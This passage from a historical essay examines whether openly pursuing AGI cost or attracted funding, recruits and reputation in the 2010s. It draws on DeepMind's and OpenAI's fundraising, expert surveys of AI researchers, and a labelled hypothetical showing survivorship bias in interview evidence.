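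Warnings also reflected on everyone else in the field. A researcher who said he was going to build AGI might look foolish, but one who said that AGI would kill everyone was implying that his colleagues were helping to bring that about. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in early 2015, Bengio said that people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering". He thought it might turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers like him. After two AI winters, the worry about money was reasonable. It also gave researchers a motive to silence colleagues who warned of extinction, although nobody in these accounts describes a funder or employer acting on it.

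Warnings could also attract money. In January 2015, the same week the Future of Life Institute published its letter, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. By the time Krueger needed a laboratory, people who warned about AI had rich donors too.

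## Did an AGI goal put off investors and recruits, or attract them?

DeepMind's founders struggled to raise money in 2010, but in their accounts they name no investor who turned them down for talking about AGI. They had no product and no revenue, which would have put off most investors anyway. Their first large backer worried that AGI would take too long to arrive. Between 2014 and 2019, Google, several technology billionaires and Microsoft put far larger sums into laboratories with the same goal, though some of them cared more about the researchers or a competitor than about AGI. Recruits also had mixed motives, since the laboratories that talked about AGI paid very well.

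### The pitch in 2010

In a conversation at Stanford, Demis Hassabis described his first pitch (transcript in McDowell, 2026). The business plan had two steps: "solve intelligence", then use it to solve everything else. He took it to venture capitalists in Britain, where there weren't many, and "people were quite confused". He told the Stanford audience that by "solve intelligence" the founders had meant building AGI.

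He didn't say whether he had used the term "AGI" to those investors. If he said only "solve intelligence", they can't have been reacting to the bad reputation of the term "AGI". Confusion is also a milder response than the eye-rolling Legg remembers from conferences. Investors can turn down a company because they don't understand how it will make money, without thinking its founders are cranks.

The angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous says almost everyone refused to invest in DeepMind, and gives good reasons: it had no product, no revenue, no path to revenue and an inexperienced founder. He looks at a couple of thousand start-ups a year and says he would have refused too. He wasn't describing a meeting he attended, so his account shows only that an investor could have refused without objecting to AGI.

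His fourth reason is wrong. Hassabis had founded a video game studio, Elixir, in 1998. Its main project was to simulate a country with about a million citizens, according to tianpan.co (2026), which summarizes *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. After five years Elixir released a game set in a single city, to mediocre reviews, and it closed in 2005. An investor who looked into this history would hardly have been more reassured, since Hassabis had promised a far larger game than he delivered. No account describes an investor bringing it up.

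The founders' own forecast was also a problem. A venture capital fund typically lasts about ten years, by the end of which it has to sell its stakes and pay back its investors. At the end of 2009, Legg gave 2028 on his blog as his average date for human-level AI. Even an investor who believed him could have concluded that AGI would come eight years too late for the fund.

Some investors probably doubted AI as a whole. In a later interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said that in 2010 "everyone thought AI was a dead end". That is an exaggeration, but an investor who believed it would also have turned down a company with a modest AI product.

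DeepMind's early results gave the skeptics some support. Its first project was a program that would learn to play the video game Pong using only the pixels on the screen. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that for months it couldn't win a point. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to wonder whether they were 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

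### How the founders reached Peter Thiel

DeepMind's first large investor came from a group of people who already believed in AGI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis spoke in August 2010. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was an "alibi" for getting one minute with Thiel. He titled the lecture "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", so he was open about the goal with this audience.

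According to millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the meeting and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who introduced them both to Thiel. Legg's ties to the institute, which might have embarrassed him in a university department, also helped DeepMind get its first large investment.

At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis opened with chess rather than AGI. He had learned that Thiel played, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) retells this story from the New York Times. The choice of chess doesn't suggest that Hassabis was hiding his AGI goal, since any founder might look for a shared interest with a billionaire who hears pitches all day, and Thiel had just paid for a conference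 about AGI.

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel at first wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but Hassabis talked him out of it. Thiel seems to have objected to the London location rather than to the AGI goal.

The AGI goal clearly helped with Thiel. He had told the same conference in 2009 that his greatest fear about the future was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. AGI's poor reputation may even have attracted him. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography says Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was "a clearly contrarian stance".

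Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder and a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, championed the deal there and flew to London for board meetings. Thiel let his partners follow their own convictions, according to Shortform's *#870* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby. If the firm had required every partner's agreement, one partner's doubts about AGI might have stopped the investment.

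One of DeepMind's early investors described its goal as "finding God's algorithm", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, who later paid for much of Krueger's laboratory, also invested, though his role was smaller than some accounts suggest. In a correction to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent.

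DeepMind's founders therefore raised their money from a small group of unusual people. This may be because AGI put off ordinary investors, but a long research project with no revenue would have needed unusual investors whatever its subject. Comparing how the same British firms treated an equally distant project, such as fusion power, would test whether AGI itself was the problem, but nobody seems to have done this.

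### The round that fell short

The most likely case of an AGI goal costing a company money came later, when DeepMind already had about fifty researchers to pay. It was trying to raise $65 million, with Founders Fund as the lead investor, which sets the terms and reassures other investors. Nosek then phoned to say that his partners at the fund no longer wanted to lead. According to tianpan.co, the round closed at just over $25 million.

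The AGI goal contributed to that loss. According to tianpan.co, the partners had grown anxious about a company that wanted to solve general intelligence but had no product and showed no sign of wanting revenue. They decided that it might spend a great deal of money and never deliver anything.

But Founders Fund had known about the goal since 2010 and had backed it. Talk of AGI had not become more embarrassing since then, while the sum had grown enormously. The firm still put in $9.2 million, which it would have been unlikely to do if it found the company's purpose ridiculous. Solina Chau, who invested for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing and was interested in the science, contributed $13.6 million, more than five times the share DeepMind had first offered her.

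The *Book review* gives different reasons for Thiel's decision, saying that by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because DeepMind was too expensive and too "mainstream". The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, and it seems to conflict with the founders' memories of being almost alone. If that reason is accurate, Thiel lost interest partly because AGI had become too respectable for him.

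Sources even disagree about whether DeepMind was short of money. The *Book review* says that funding constraints pushed DeepMind into selling itself, and tianpan.co describes cash running low in late 2013. Hodson, writing in 2019 from interviews with 25 mostly anonymous sources, says there was "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for many hours, which helps with the details of a private deal but also means that much of the story comes from one of the people involved.

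In either version, the partners seem to have based their decision on cost and time. It would count as a penalty for talking about AGI only if the same partners would have led a $65 million round for a company whose goal was equally distant but had a more respectable name, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they would have.

### Why Google paid

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, tianpan.co at $650 million, and Fortune's interviewer at about $500 million. By Hodson's figures, the early investors made a 5,000 percent return.

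Larry Page, who then ran Google, treated AGI as a reason to do the deal. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in autumn 2013, he argued to Hassabis that Hassabis could spend most of a career building the computing resources that AGI would require, or use the ones Google had already built. Hodson adds that Page had said early in his career that he founded Google solely to create an AI company, and that his father had studied neural networks in the 1960s.

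Hassabis recalls similar reasons for selling to Google. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he says that DeepMind wanted to be the first company to build AGI and that Google's computers would speed this up. He knew the founders were "sort of underselling". He turned down a higher offer from Facebook because he had found Mark Zuckerberg, over dinner, just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI, and he wanted a buyer who thought AI would matter more.

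The price negotiations had much less to do with AGI. Google valued DeepMind by counting its researchers, which means it was mostly buying scarce skills. Its negotiator proposed paying about $10 million for each of the 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total, tianpan.co reports. DeepMind's side argued that the company was worth nearly twice that, and used Facebook's interest to push up the offer.

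By then DeepMind could also show a successor to its Pong program that had learned seven Atari games from the pixels and the score, without any changes between games. It beat earlier methods on six of them and the best human scores on three. Investors in 2010 had to rely on the founders' claims, but a buyer in late 2013 could watch the program play. The AGI goal helped bring Page and Hassabis together, but the price probably depended more on the researchers and their results.

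Musk tried to stop the sale because he took AGI seriously. He told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, and worked with Nosek on a rival bid. They never made a written offer. Still, Musk's fear of AGI nearly produced a second buyer, and it later brought OpenAI much of its early money.

### Vicarious, OpenAI and Microsoft

In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, a Californian start-up called Vicarious raised $40 million from investors including Musk, Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher, the Wall Street Journal reported. Co-founder Dileep George had earlier helped Jeff Hawkins start his brain-inspired AI company. The other founder, Scott Phoenix, told the newspaper that Vicarious wanted to reproduce in software the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, language and reasoning. He said the result would be a computer that thinks like a person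 but doesn't need to eat or sleep.

That describes AGI without using the term, and it didn't put these investors off, though they may not all have liked it for the same reason. Musk told CNBC that June that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. He was apparently watching for a danger that Zuckerberg, another of the investors, didn't believe in.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a much larger sum, $1 billion, committed by funders including Musk, Altman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Much of the money never arrived. In 2024, OpenAI said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It is therefore better to treat the $1 billion as evidence of what rich people were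 willing to support publicly than as money raised.

Donors also don't expect to be repaid, so the lack of a product or a date matters much less to them than to the venture capitalists who found DeepMind's plan confusing. Musk gave entirely because of the AGI goal, since he expected AGI to be powerful and wanted a counterweight to Google. The other donors' motives are harder to determine because the launch statement was so guarded about the goal.

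Microsoft's investment is a better test because Microsoft is a public company and expected something in return. OpenAI announced on July 22, 2019 that Microsoft would invest $1 billion to support it in building AGI, and the announcement used the term in its first sentence. By then, at least, a company could talk publicly about AGI and still attract a large investment from one of the most conventional businesses in the industry.

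Microsoft's executives had more immediate concerns in private. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had at first been dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own researchers competed to produce impressive game-playing programs. He became worried when he looked at Google's language models and how far behind Microsoft was in the computing needed to train them. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

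The terms fit those concerns. OpenAI would use Microsoft's cloud computers, and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies", meaning useful products developed before AGI. Microsoft could therefore expect a return even if AGI never arrived. DeepMind had offered its first investors nothing comparable in 2010. Microsoft accepted the AGI goal and may have found it appealing, but its fear of Google explains the timing better.

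### What drew the researchers

None of these accounts names a researcher who turned down DeepMind or OpenAI because of the AGI goal. Such people may well exist, but someone who thought the goal was silly would probably never have applied, and would have had no reason to tell a journalist about it later. Recruits are much easier to find, and they give several reasons for joining.

DeepMind hired many of its early researchers in Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had known DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", with talented people whom American companies were overlooking. He is describing people those companies missed because of where they lived, so a London company with a less exciting goal could have hired them too. His account is therefore weak evidence that AGI's low standing helped DeepMind by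 keeping competitors away while the laboratory was small.

Ben Faulkner, DeepMind's former operations manager, gave Hodson a more personal explanation, calling Hassabis "a bit of a magnet". David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had been friends with Hassabis since they were undergraduates at Cambridge, and they had talked about a Go program ever since. Their friendship and the game mattered to Silver, and AGI may have too.

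Hodson also reports that employees valued Hassabis's research program because it offered important work without the pressures of academia. By 2019 they rarely left, which he attributes to an "exhilarating mission and handsome pay". DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and lost £282 million that year. With pay this high, low turnover is poor evidence of how much employees cared about AGI.

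The AGI goal may have made working at DeepMind slightly worse. Some of its researchers complained to Hodson that they needed several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind was being careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Researchers who wanted to publish freely therefore had a reason other than ridicule to avoid the laboratory.

OpenAI could offer that freedom, at least at first. Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, told Haikara in *This U of T alum is leading AI research* that OpenAI would share all its results and code in the short term. He also said it would be good for researchers to help one another and not be "insulated" inside an inward-looking organization. That appeals to people who want to work as academics do but earn an industry salary, whatever they think of AGI.

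Sutskever told Haikara that leaving Google had been "an extremely difficult decision". He had been very happy there, and would have been "taking no risk by staying". The interview doesn't record why he decided to leave. But he was clearly not embarrassed by the AGI goal. He told his old university's news service, where former professors might read it, that people would quite possibly build a system as capable as a human "in every meaningful dimension" within their lifetimes. By then he was among the best-known researchers in deep learning, so he was taking less of a risk than a student would have.

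On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk in an email that he believed OpenAI's first recruits were all motivated by the mission. But he had heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, and he still asked if Musk would object to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He wrote that the raise would be a good signal that OpenAI would look after them.

OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Sutskever a total of more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000, as Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2018. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding member, had said in 2016 that competing offers were two or three times what he considered his market value, and that they put him off.

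These refusals are the best evidence that something besides salary drew people to OpenAI. It could have been the AGI goal, the promise of openness, the chance to help found a laboratory, the wish to work with Sutskever, or some mix of these. A researcher who took the job in 2015 turned down even more money elsewhere, but the figures show that OpenAI still paid very well, so joining an AGI laboratory was not a financial sacrifice in any ordinary sense.

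### Taylor's argument that near dates pay

In July 2019, just before the Microsoft deal, Jessica Taylor argued in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* that predicting that AGI would arrive soon brought in money. Taylor had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The essay was written during the period itself, and it contradicts the claim that talking about AGI carried a penalty.

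She reasons that entrepreneurs in general get more funding if they are optimistic about their projects, because anyone asking for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it. An AI project is worth more if success is near, so people who want money for AI have a reason to give early dates, and funders will hear more from those who do.

Taylor's main example was the Human Brain Project. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind it, had predicted in 2009 that the human brain could be simulated within ten years, and the European Union later committed more than a billion euros to the project. This may be the failed project that Linas Vepstas vaguely remembered when he wrote about officials in Brussels. Taylor also pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which led Americans to call for more US spending on AI to avoid falling behind.

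In the essay, Taylor presents her view as an opinion with suggestive evidence, not proof. Much of the reaction on LessWrong concerned the word "scam". Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to using such words for people who honestly report a biased conclusion. A researcher who sincerely expects AGI in ten years isn't deceiving anyone, even if the forecast attracts donors. This is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because an incentive can favor early forecasts without anybody lying.

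Her examples are a more serious weakness. The Human Brain Project was a neuroscience program, and many optimistic projects asked for money in those years and got none, so one success can't show that optimism was the reason. Testing the claim would require comparing the funding of AI projects that gave early dates with that of similar projects that gave late ones.

The laboratories' history supports only part of that claim. DeepMind's founders expected AGI to take nearly two decades, a long time by venture capital standards. OpenAI's launch statement and Charter gave no date. These laboratories attracted money more through the size of the goal, or fear of who else might reach it, than by promising that it was close. Private forecasts may have been different. In a July 2017 email to Musk, one of OpenAI's main donors, Sutskever talked of AGI in a few years.

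Taylor's argument and the founders' memories can both be right, because they concern different audiences. Talk of AGI could reasonably put off a professor who reviewed grants and still attract Thiel. The professor gained nothing if a young colleague's wild forecast came true, and might be blamed for funding the colleague if it didn't. Thiel risked £1.4 million that he could afford to lose and stood to make fifty times as much.

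## How common was the penalty, and when did it fade?

No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers about whether they ever lost a grant, a job, a publication or an investment because they talked about AGI. Since 2012, several teams have surveyed thousands of researchers, but only about topics such as when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. Nobody therefore knows whether 1% or half of those who spoke openly about AGI were penalized in these ways.

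Recent work has the same gap. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Fear of what colleagues would think might be one reason people never looked into those arguments, but none of the nine statements covered it.

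The surveys are still useful as indirect evidence because they record what researchers said they believed when no colleague could see their answers and, in one case, what they thought their colleagues believed. If most researchers privately took human-level AI seriously in years when few of them talked about it, something kept them quiet, though it may not have been fear.

### What researchers said in private

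*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted between November 2012 and May 2013. Replies came from 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 72 of 111 people at two AGI meetings in Oxford, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. In total, 170 of 549 people replied (31%). More than two-fifths of the replies came from people at the AGI meetings, so the pooled results lean toward enthusiasts.

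The two philosophers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a new term for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They explain that they avoided existing terms, including "artificial general intelligence", because these would have associated the questionnaire with "certain groups or opinions". This is good evidence that in 2012 two people who wanted the subject taken seriously thought "AGI" might bias the answers. But they also avoided "artificial intelligence" and "cognitive system", which nobody considered scandalous. They were wary of "human-level intelligence" too, because it was hard to pin down and "generates resistance", so that phrase may not have been as safe a substitute for "AGI" as it looks in hindsight.

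The median respondent gave even odds of such a machine by 2040. Among the 29 highly cited authors, the median date was 2050, only ten years later than in the AGI group. Seven of the 170 respondents said the odds would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom also went back to 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. One of those who refused, the philosopher and longtime AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, told them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and let them print his name.

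Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had a better sample of the people who built deep learning. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. They kept the survey confidential and offered payment. They left its subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would be no more likely to respond, which also meant that researchers who found the topic embarrassing couldn't decline the invitation for that reason. Those who replied differed only slightly from a sample of those who didn't in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

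Together, these researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance that this would happen within nine. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a researcher gave. So if junior researchers said less about AGI in public than famous ones, it was probably not because they privately thought it was further off.

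In the fall of 2019, a team with several of the same members repeated the survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and received 524 responses (20%), of which only 296 had usable forecasts. A companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), gives 3,030 people contacted and a 17% response rate. The larger figure probably includes people from the 2016 survey whom the team contacted again, though the numbers don't quite add up.

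| Survey | Dates | People asked | Replies | What the machine must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549 in four groups | 170 (31%) | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 1,634 conference authors | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | About 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2,652 conference authors | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

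The three dates rest on different definitions, and the first is for the machine that is easiest to build, so the 20-year gap between it and the other two doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

Skepticism had been stronger a few years earlier, at least at one 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project. The organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, 41% of 123 votes were for "never" and another 41% for more than fifty years. Most of those voting would have sincerely doubted a speaker who promised such a machine within twenty years.

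By 2016 the typical machine learning researcher thought human-level AI was possible but decades away. Colleagues who scoffed at a ten-year forecast were therefore expressing a common opinion, but those who scoffed at the idea of ever reaching human-level AI were probably in the minority.

### Answering under one's own name

A researcher risks almost nothing by entering a date in an anonymous web form. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a later survey in the same series, began by promising to keep each person's responses anonymous in the published data, so potential referees of a respondent's next paper would never learn what the respondent had written. Researchers whose careers would have suffered badly from talking about AGI could therefore give the same answers as researchers who would have suffered nothing.

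Survey respondents also don't have to bring the subject up. Someone who raises AGI in a seminar or a job interview can be judged for raising it as well as for the opinion. Like a secret ballot, the surveys show how many people hold a view but not whether it is safe to express it publicly.

A series of email interviews is better evidence on this point, because the people in it gave their names. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, questioned 37 experts, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. He began in 2011 and finished in 2012 or 2013. His standard message, which *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces, used the term that Müller and Bostrom avoided. It said he wanted to learn about "the academic perception of artificial general intelligence" and its risks, and asked for permission to publish the answers. He added that he was not a journalist, had no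 formal academic ties, and was writing for a community blog.

Kruel offered professors very little. Some readers of the series thought his letter looked crankish and worried that it would prejudice researchers against the subject. Experts answered anyway, including Shane Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Littman, a specialist in reinforcement learning. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* also lists people with no connection to AGI, such as the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

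Kruel asked by what year AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty people gave full numerical answers, and the median year they gave for a 50% chance was 2035. That is earlier than the median in any of the three anonymous surveys, whereas we would expect a later date if signing their answers had made people cautious. But enthusiasts had the most reason to reply to a stranger's email. Of the 27 people whose predictions were detailed enough to analyze, AI Impacts counts 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers.

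The interviewees were just as blunt about danger. When asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, Pat Hayes, who had long opposed human-level AI as a goal, wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer wrote that loss of human dominance was "a foregone conclusion", and that people would survive only if their robot masters decided to keep some around. Most respondents' views were closer to Hayes's, so few had to express an unpopular view about extinction under their own names. All of them, though, had agreed to discuss the subject in public.

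At least one employer was pleased to publicize its researcher's interview. In *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, the Icelandic research institute IIIM advertised interviews with John Laird and its own Kristinn Thórisson, and presented both men as helping to dispel misconceptions about AI. IIIM probably didn't think the topic shameful, but an institute that employed a well-known AGI researcher was never likely to.

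The series shows that in 2011 and 2012 a few dozen established people would discuss AGI under their own names when a stranger asked. It doesn't show how many refused, since nobody seems to have recorded how many emails Kruel sent. He addressed his messages to "Professor/Dr", so he was writing to people who already had doctorates. Gowers had won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and could have said almost anything about AI without harming his career.

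Müller and Bostrom note that the survey at the 2009 AGI conference wasn't anonymous either. But people there had already shown their interest in AGI by attending, so they had little reason to hide it.

### Did researchers misjudge one another?

A taboo can survive after most people have stopped believing in it. If each researcher privately thinks AGI is worth discussing but assumes that colleagues would disapprove, everyone stays quiet, and the silence seems to confirm the assumption. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Detecting it in a survey requires asking people both what they think and what they believe others think.

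One survey did this for AGI, though only after the decade was over. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in its target group of researchers who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up roughly 5% of the approximately 6,300 people who qualified.

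Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could say they knew too little, that the question was badly posed, or that they would rather not answer. One statement was that understanding the potential development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be "a significant priority for NLP researchers". Of those who took a side, 58% agreed or weakly agreed.

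At the end of each section, respondents guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range. For the statement on AGI, the average guess was 56%, almost exactly the share who actually agreed. For a second statement, that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, the average guess and the actual share were both 57%.

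Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on some other subjects. They guessed that 47% believed scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did, and that 53% wanted more insight from neighboring sciences, when 82% did. So the method could detect false beliefs about colleagues' views, and it found none on AGI.

This is fairly good evidence that mistakenly believing everyone else was hostile was not what kept language researchers silent about AGI by mid-2022. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, as the researchers who ran the survey acknowledge. People who have no idea what their colleagues think may pick the middle range, near 50%, and seem well informed because that is only eight points from the true figure of 58%.

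Many individual guesses can be far off even when the average guess is accurate. In the longer first version of their paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) sorted respondents by how confident they were in their guesses. Even the most accurate group was off by an average of 18.5 points over the whole survey, and people who called themselves completely confident did worst. Some of that error comes from using ranges 20 points wide. Still, a fair number of researchers may have greatly underestimated support for AGI, while others overestimated it.

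The sample may not represent the field well. US residents made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Senior people were probably overrepresented too. The researchers also deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought best, so two people who agreed with the statement might have meant different things by AGI.

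Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle the question of stigma, because people can disagree with colleagues without thinking less of them. The 42% who didn't want AGI to be a priority may have respected those who did, or may have looked down on them. Michael and colleagues described AGI as a controversy that the community recognized as one, and advised writers not to take either side for granted, which suggests an open argument rather than a fringe view.

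In their introduction, they also describe how the harm could happen. They write that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic that seems important because the community doesn't value it and "it would be hard to get past review". They offer this as an example of why beliefs about colleagues matter, not as a finding.

### Counting projects and papers

Counts of AGI projects suggest that open work on AGI was uncommon but not vanishing by the end of the decade. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, looked for every active project in the world and found 45 in 2017. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72. Most of the increase came from a more thorough search. When they applied it to 2017, they found 70 projects for that year, 57 of which were still active in 2020.

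The number of AGI projects hardly changed between 2017 and 2020, although AGI is supposed to have become more acceptable in those years. There were slightly fewer academic projects and slightly more corporate ones by the end, when companies ran about half of the total. Researchers may have left universities because universities disliked the subject, but companies also offered more money and computers.

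The researchers relied on what projects published about themselves, mostly in English. A group that hid its interest in AGI from its university would not have been counted, so a strong stigma would make the figures too low. But the researchers also found many projects that said they focused on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, which they listed separately. By 2020, some people apparently thought the label was worth claiming even if they weren't doing the work. This is some of the better evidence that the term had become an asset, at least for small companies.

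Papers that name AGI are much rarer. According to one report, only two of the 5,630 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had the term in their titles. By then the largest AI companies were openly trying to build AGI and hiring from the same conference, so researchers had far less reason to fear using the term than in 2012.

A paper's title normally describes the work done. A researcher who makes training 10% faster may hope this will help produce AGI, but the paper is about training. Similarly, few cancer researchers put "cure for cancer" in a title, although they hope for one and nobody would mock them for it. Since "AGI" was this rare in 2025, its rarity at NeurIPS in 2012 is poor evidence that researchers were afraid to use it.

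Stigma would make the term "AGI" rare, but so would a lack of results to report, a preference for exact language, or a belief that AGI was too far off to study. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about people's reasons, so Legg's 2009 remark about acquaintances who feared seeming like cranks is more useful here than any count of titles.

### Why interviews can't supply the missing number

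Interviewing people who talked openly about AGI and counting how many suffered for it can't replace a survey. Even if everyone told the truth, the count would be unreliable, because interviewers mostly find people who stayed in the field.

Suppose that 100 researchers talk openly about AGI and colleagues mock 80 of them. In a mild world, 10 of the 100 lose their posts as a result of the talk and leave the field. In a harsh world, 50 do. Suppose also that being mocked has no bearing on who loses a post, so that the mocked and the unmocked lose them at the same rate. Years later, a journalist interviews ten of those who stayed. (All of these numbers are invented.)

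| | Mild world | Harsh world |
|---|---|---|
| Open speakers | 100 | 100 |
| Mocked | 80 | 80 |
| Lose their posts and leave | 10 | 50 |
| Stay in the field | 90 | 50 |
| Stay, and were mocked | 72 | 40 |
| Of ten interviewed, recall mockery | About 8 | About 8 |
| Of ten interviewed, lost a post | 0 | 0 |

In both worlds, the journalist hears that nearly everyone was laughed at and nobody lost a job, even though the penalty was five times as common in one as in the other. Interviewing forty of the people who stayed instead of ten wouldn't help, because the journalist would hear roughly 32 stories of mockery in either world.

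Interviews could even make the harsher field seem kinder if mockery and job loss went together, as they probably would. Suppose everyone who lost a post had also been mocked. In the harsh world, 30 of the 50 who stayed would have been mocked, so about six of the ten interviewees would remember it. In the mild world, 70 of the 90 who stayed would have been mocked, so about eight of the ten would remember it.

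Most of the testimony about the 2010s comes from people who stayed in the field and did well. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that eye-rolling was common among people like them. They don't report lost jobs, but that is much weaker evidence that lost jobs were rare.

A researcher could avoid this problem by starting with a list of names drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as Kruel's 37 interviewees or everyone who spoke at the AGI conferences between 2008 and 2012. The researcher would then find out where each person was working five and ten years later, including those who had left, and compare them with similar researchers who never mentioned AGI. The comparison is necessary because many academics lose temporary posts whatever they talk about. The names are public, but nobody seems to have done such a study.

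### When did attitudes change?

The best single date for the change is 2020, when Legg said that the idea of AGI was gaining acceptance after years on the fringe. Other accounts put the change earlier or later, depending on the audience. Rich investors were backing AGI laboratories by 2014, and open mockery of David Krueger had mostly stopped by 2016, but in 2020 Lex Fridman still called AGI "the outcast" at NeurIPS. Academic machine learning seems to have been among the last places where the term became respectable.

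The 2019 survey is evidence that at least part of the change came before 2020. Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Among the technology companies listed, OpenAI and DeepMind were in the more trusted group, along with Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best-known laboratories publicly committed to building AGI, and OpenAI's Charter had been out for more than a year. They would probably have scored worse if most of the field had still thought of AGI companies as cranks or frauds, although a respondent could trust a laboratory's intentions and still find its goal silly.

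Concern about safety had also become more common. In 2016, 48% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. In a 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority. The 2019 survey defined safety broadly, which may explain some of the increase.

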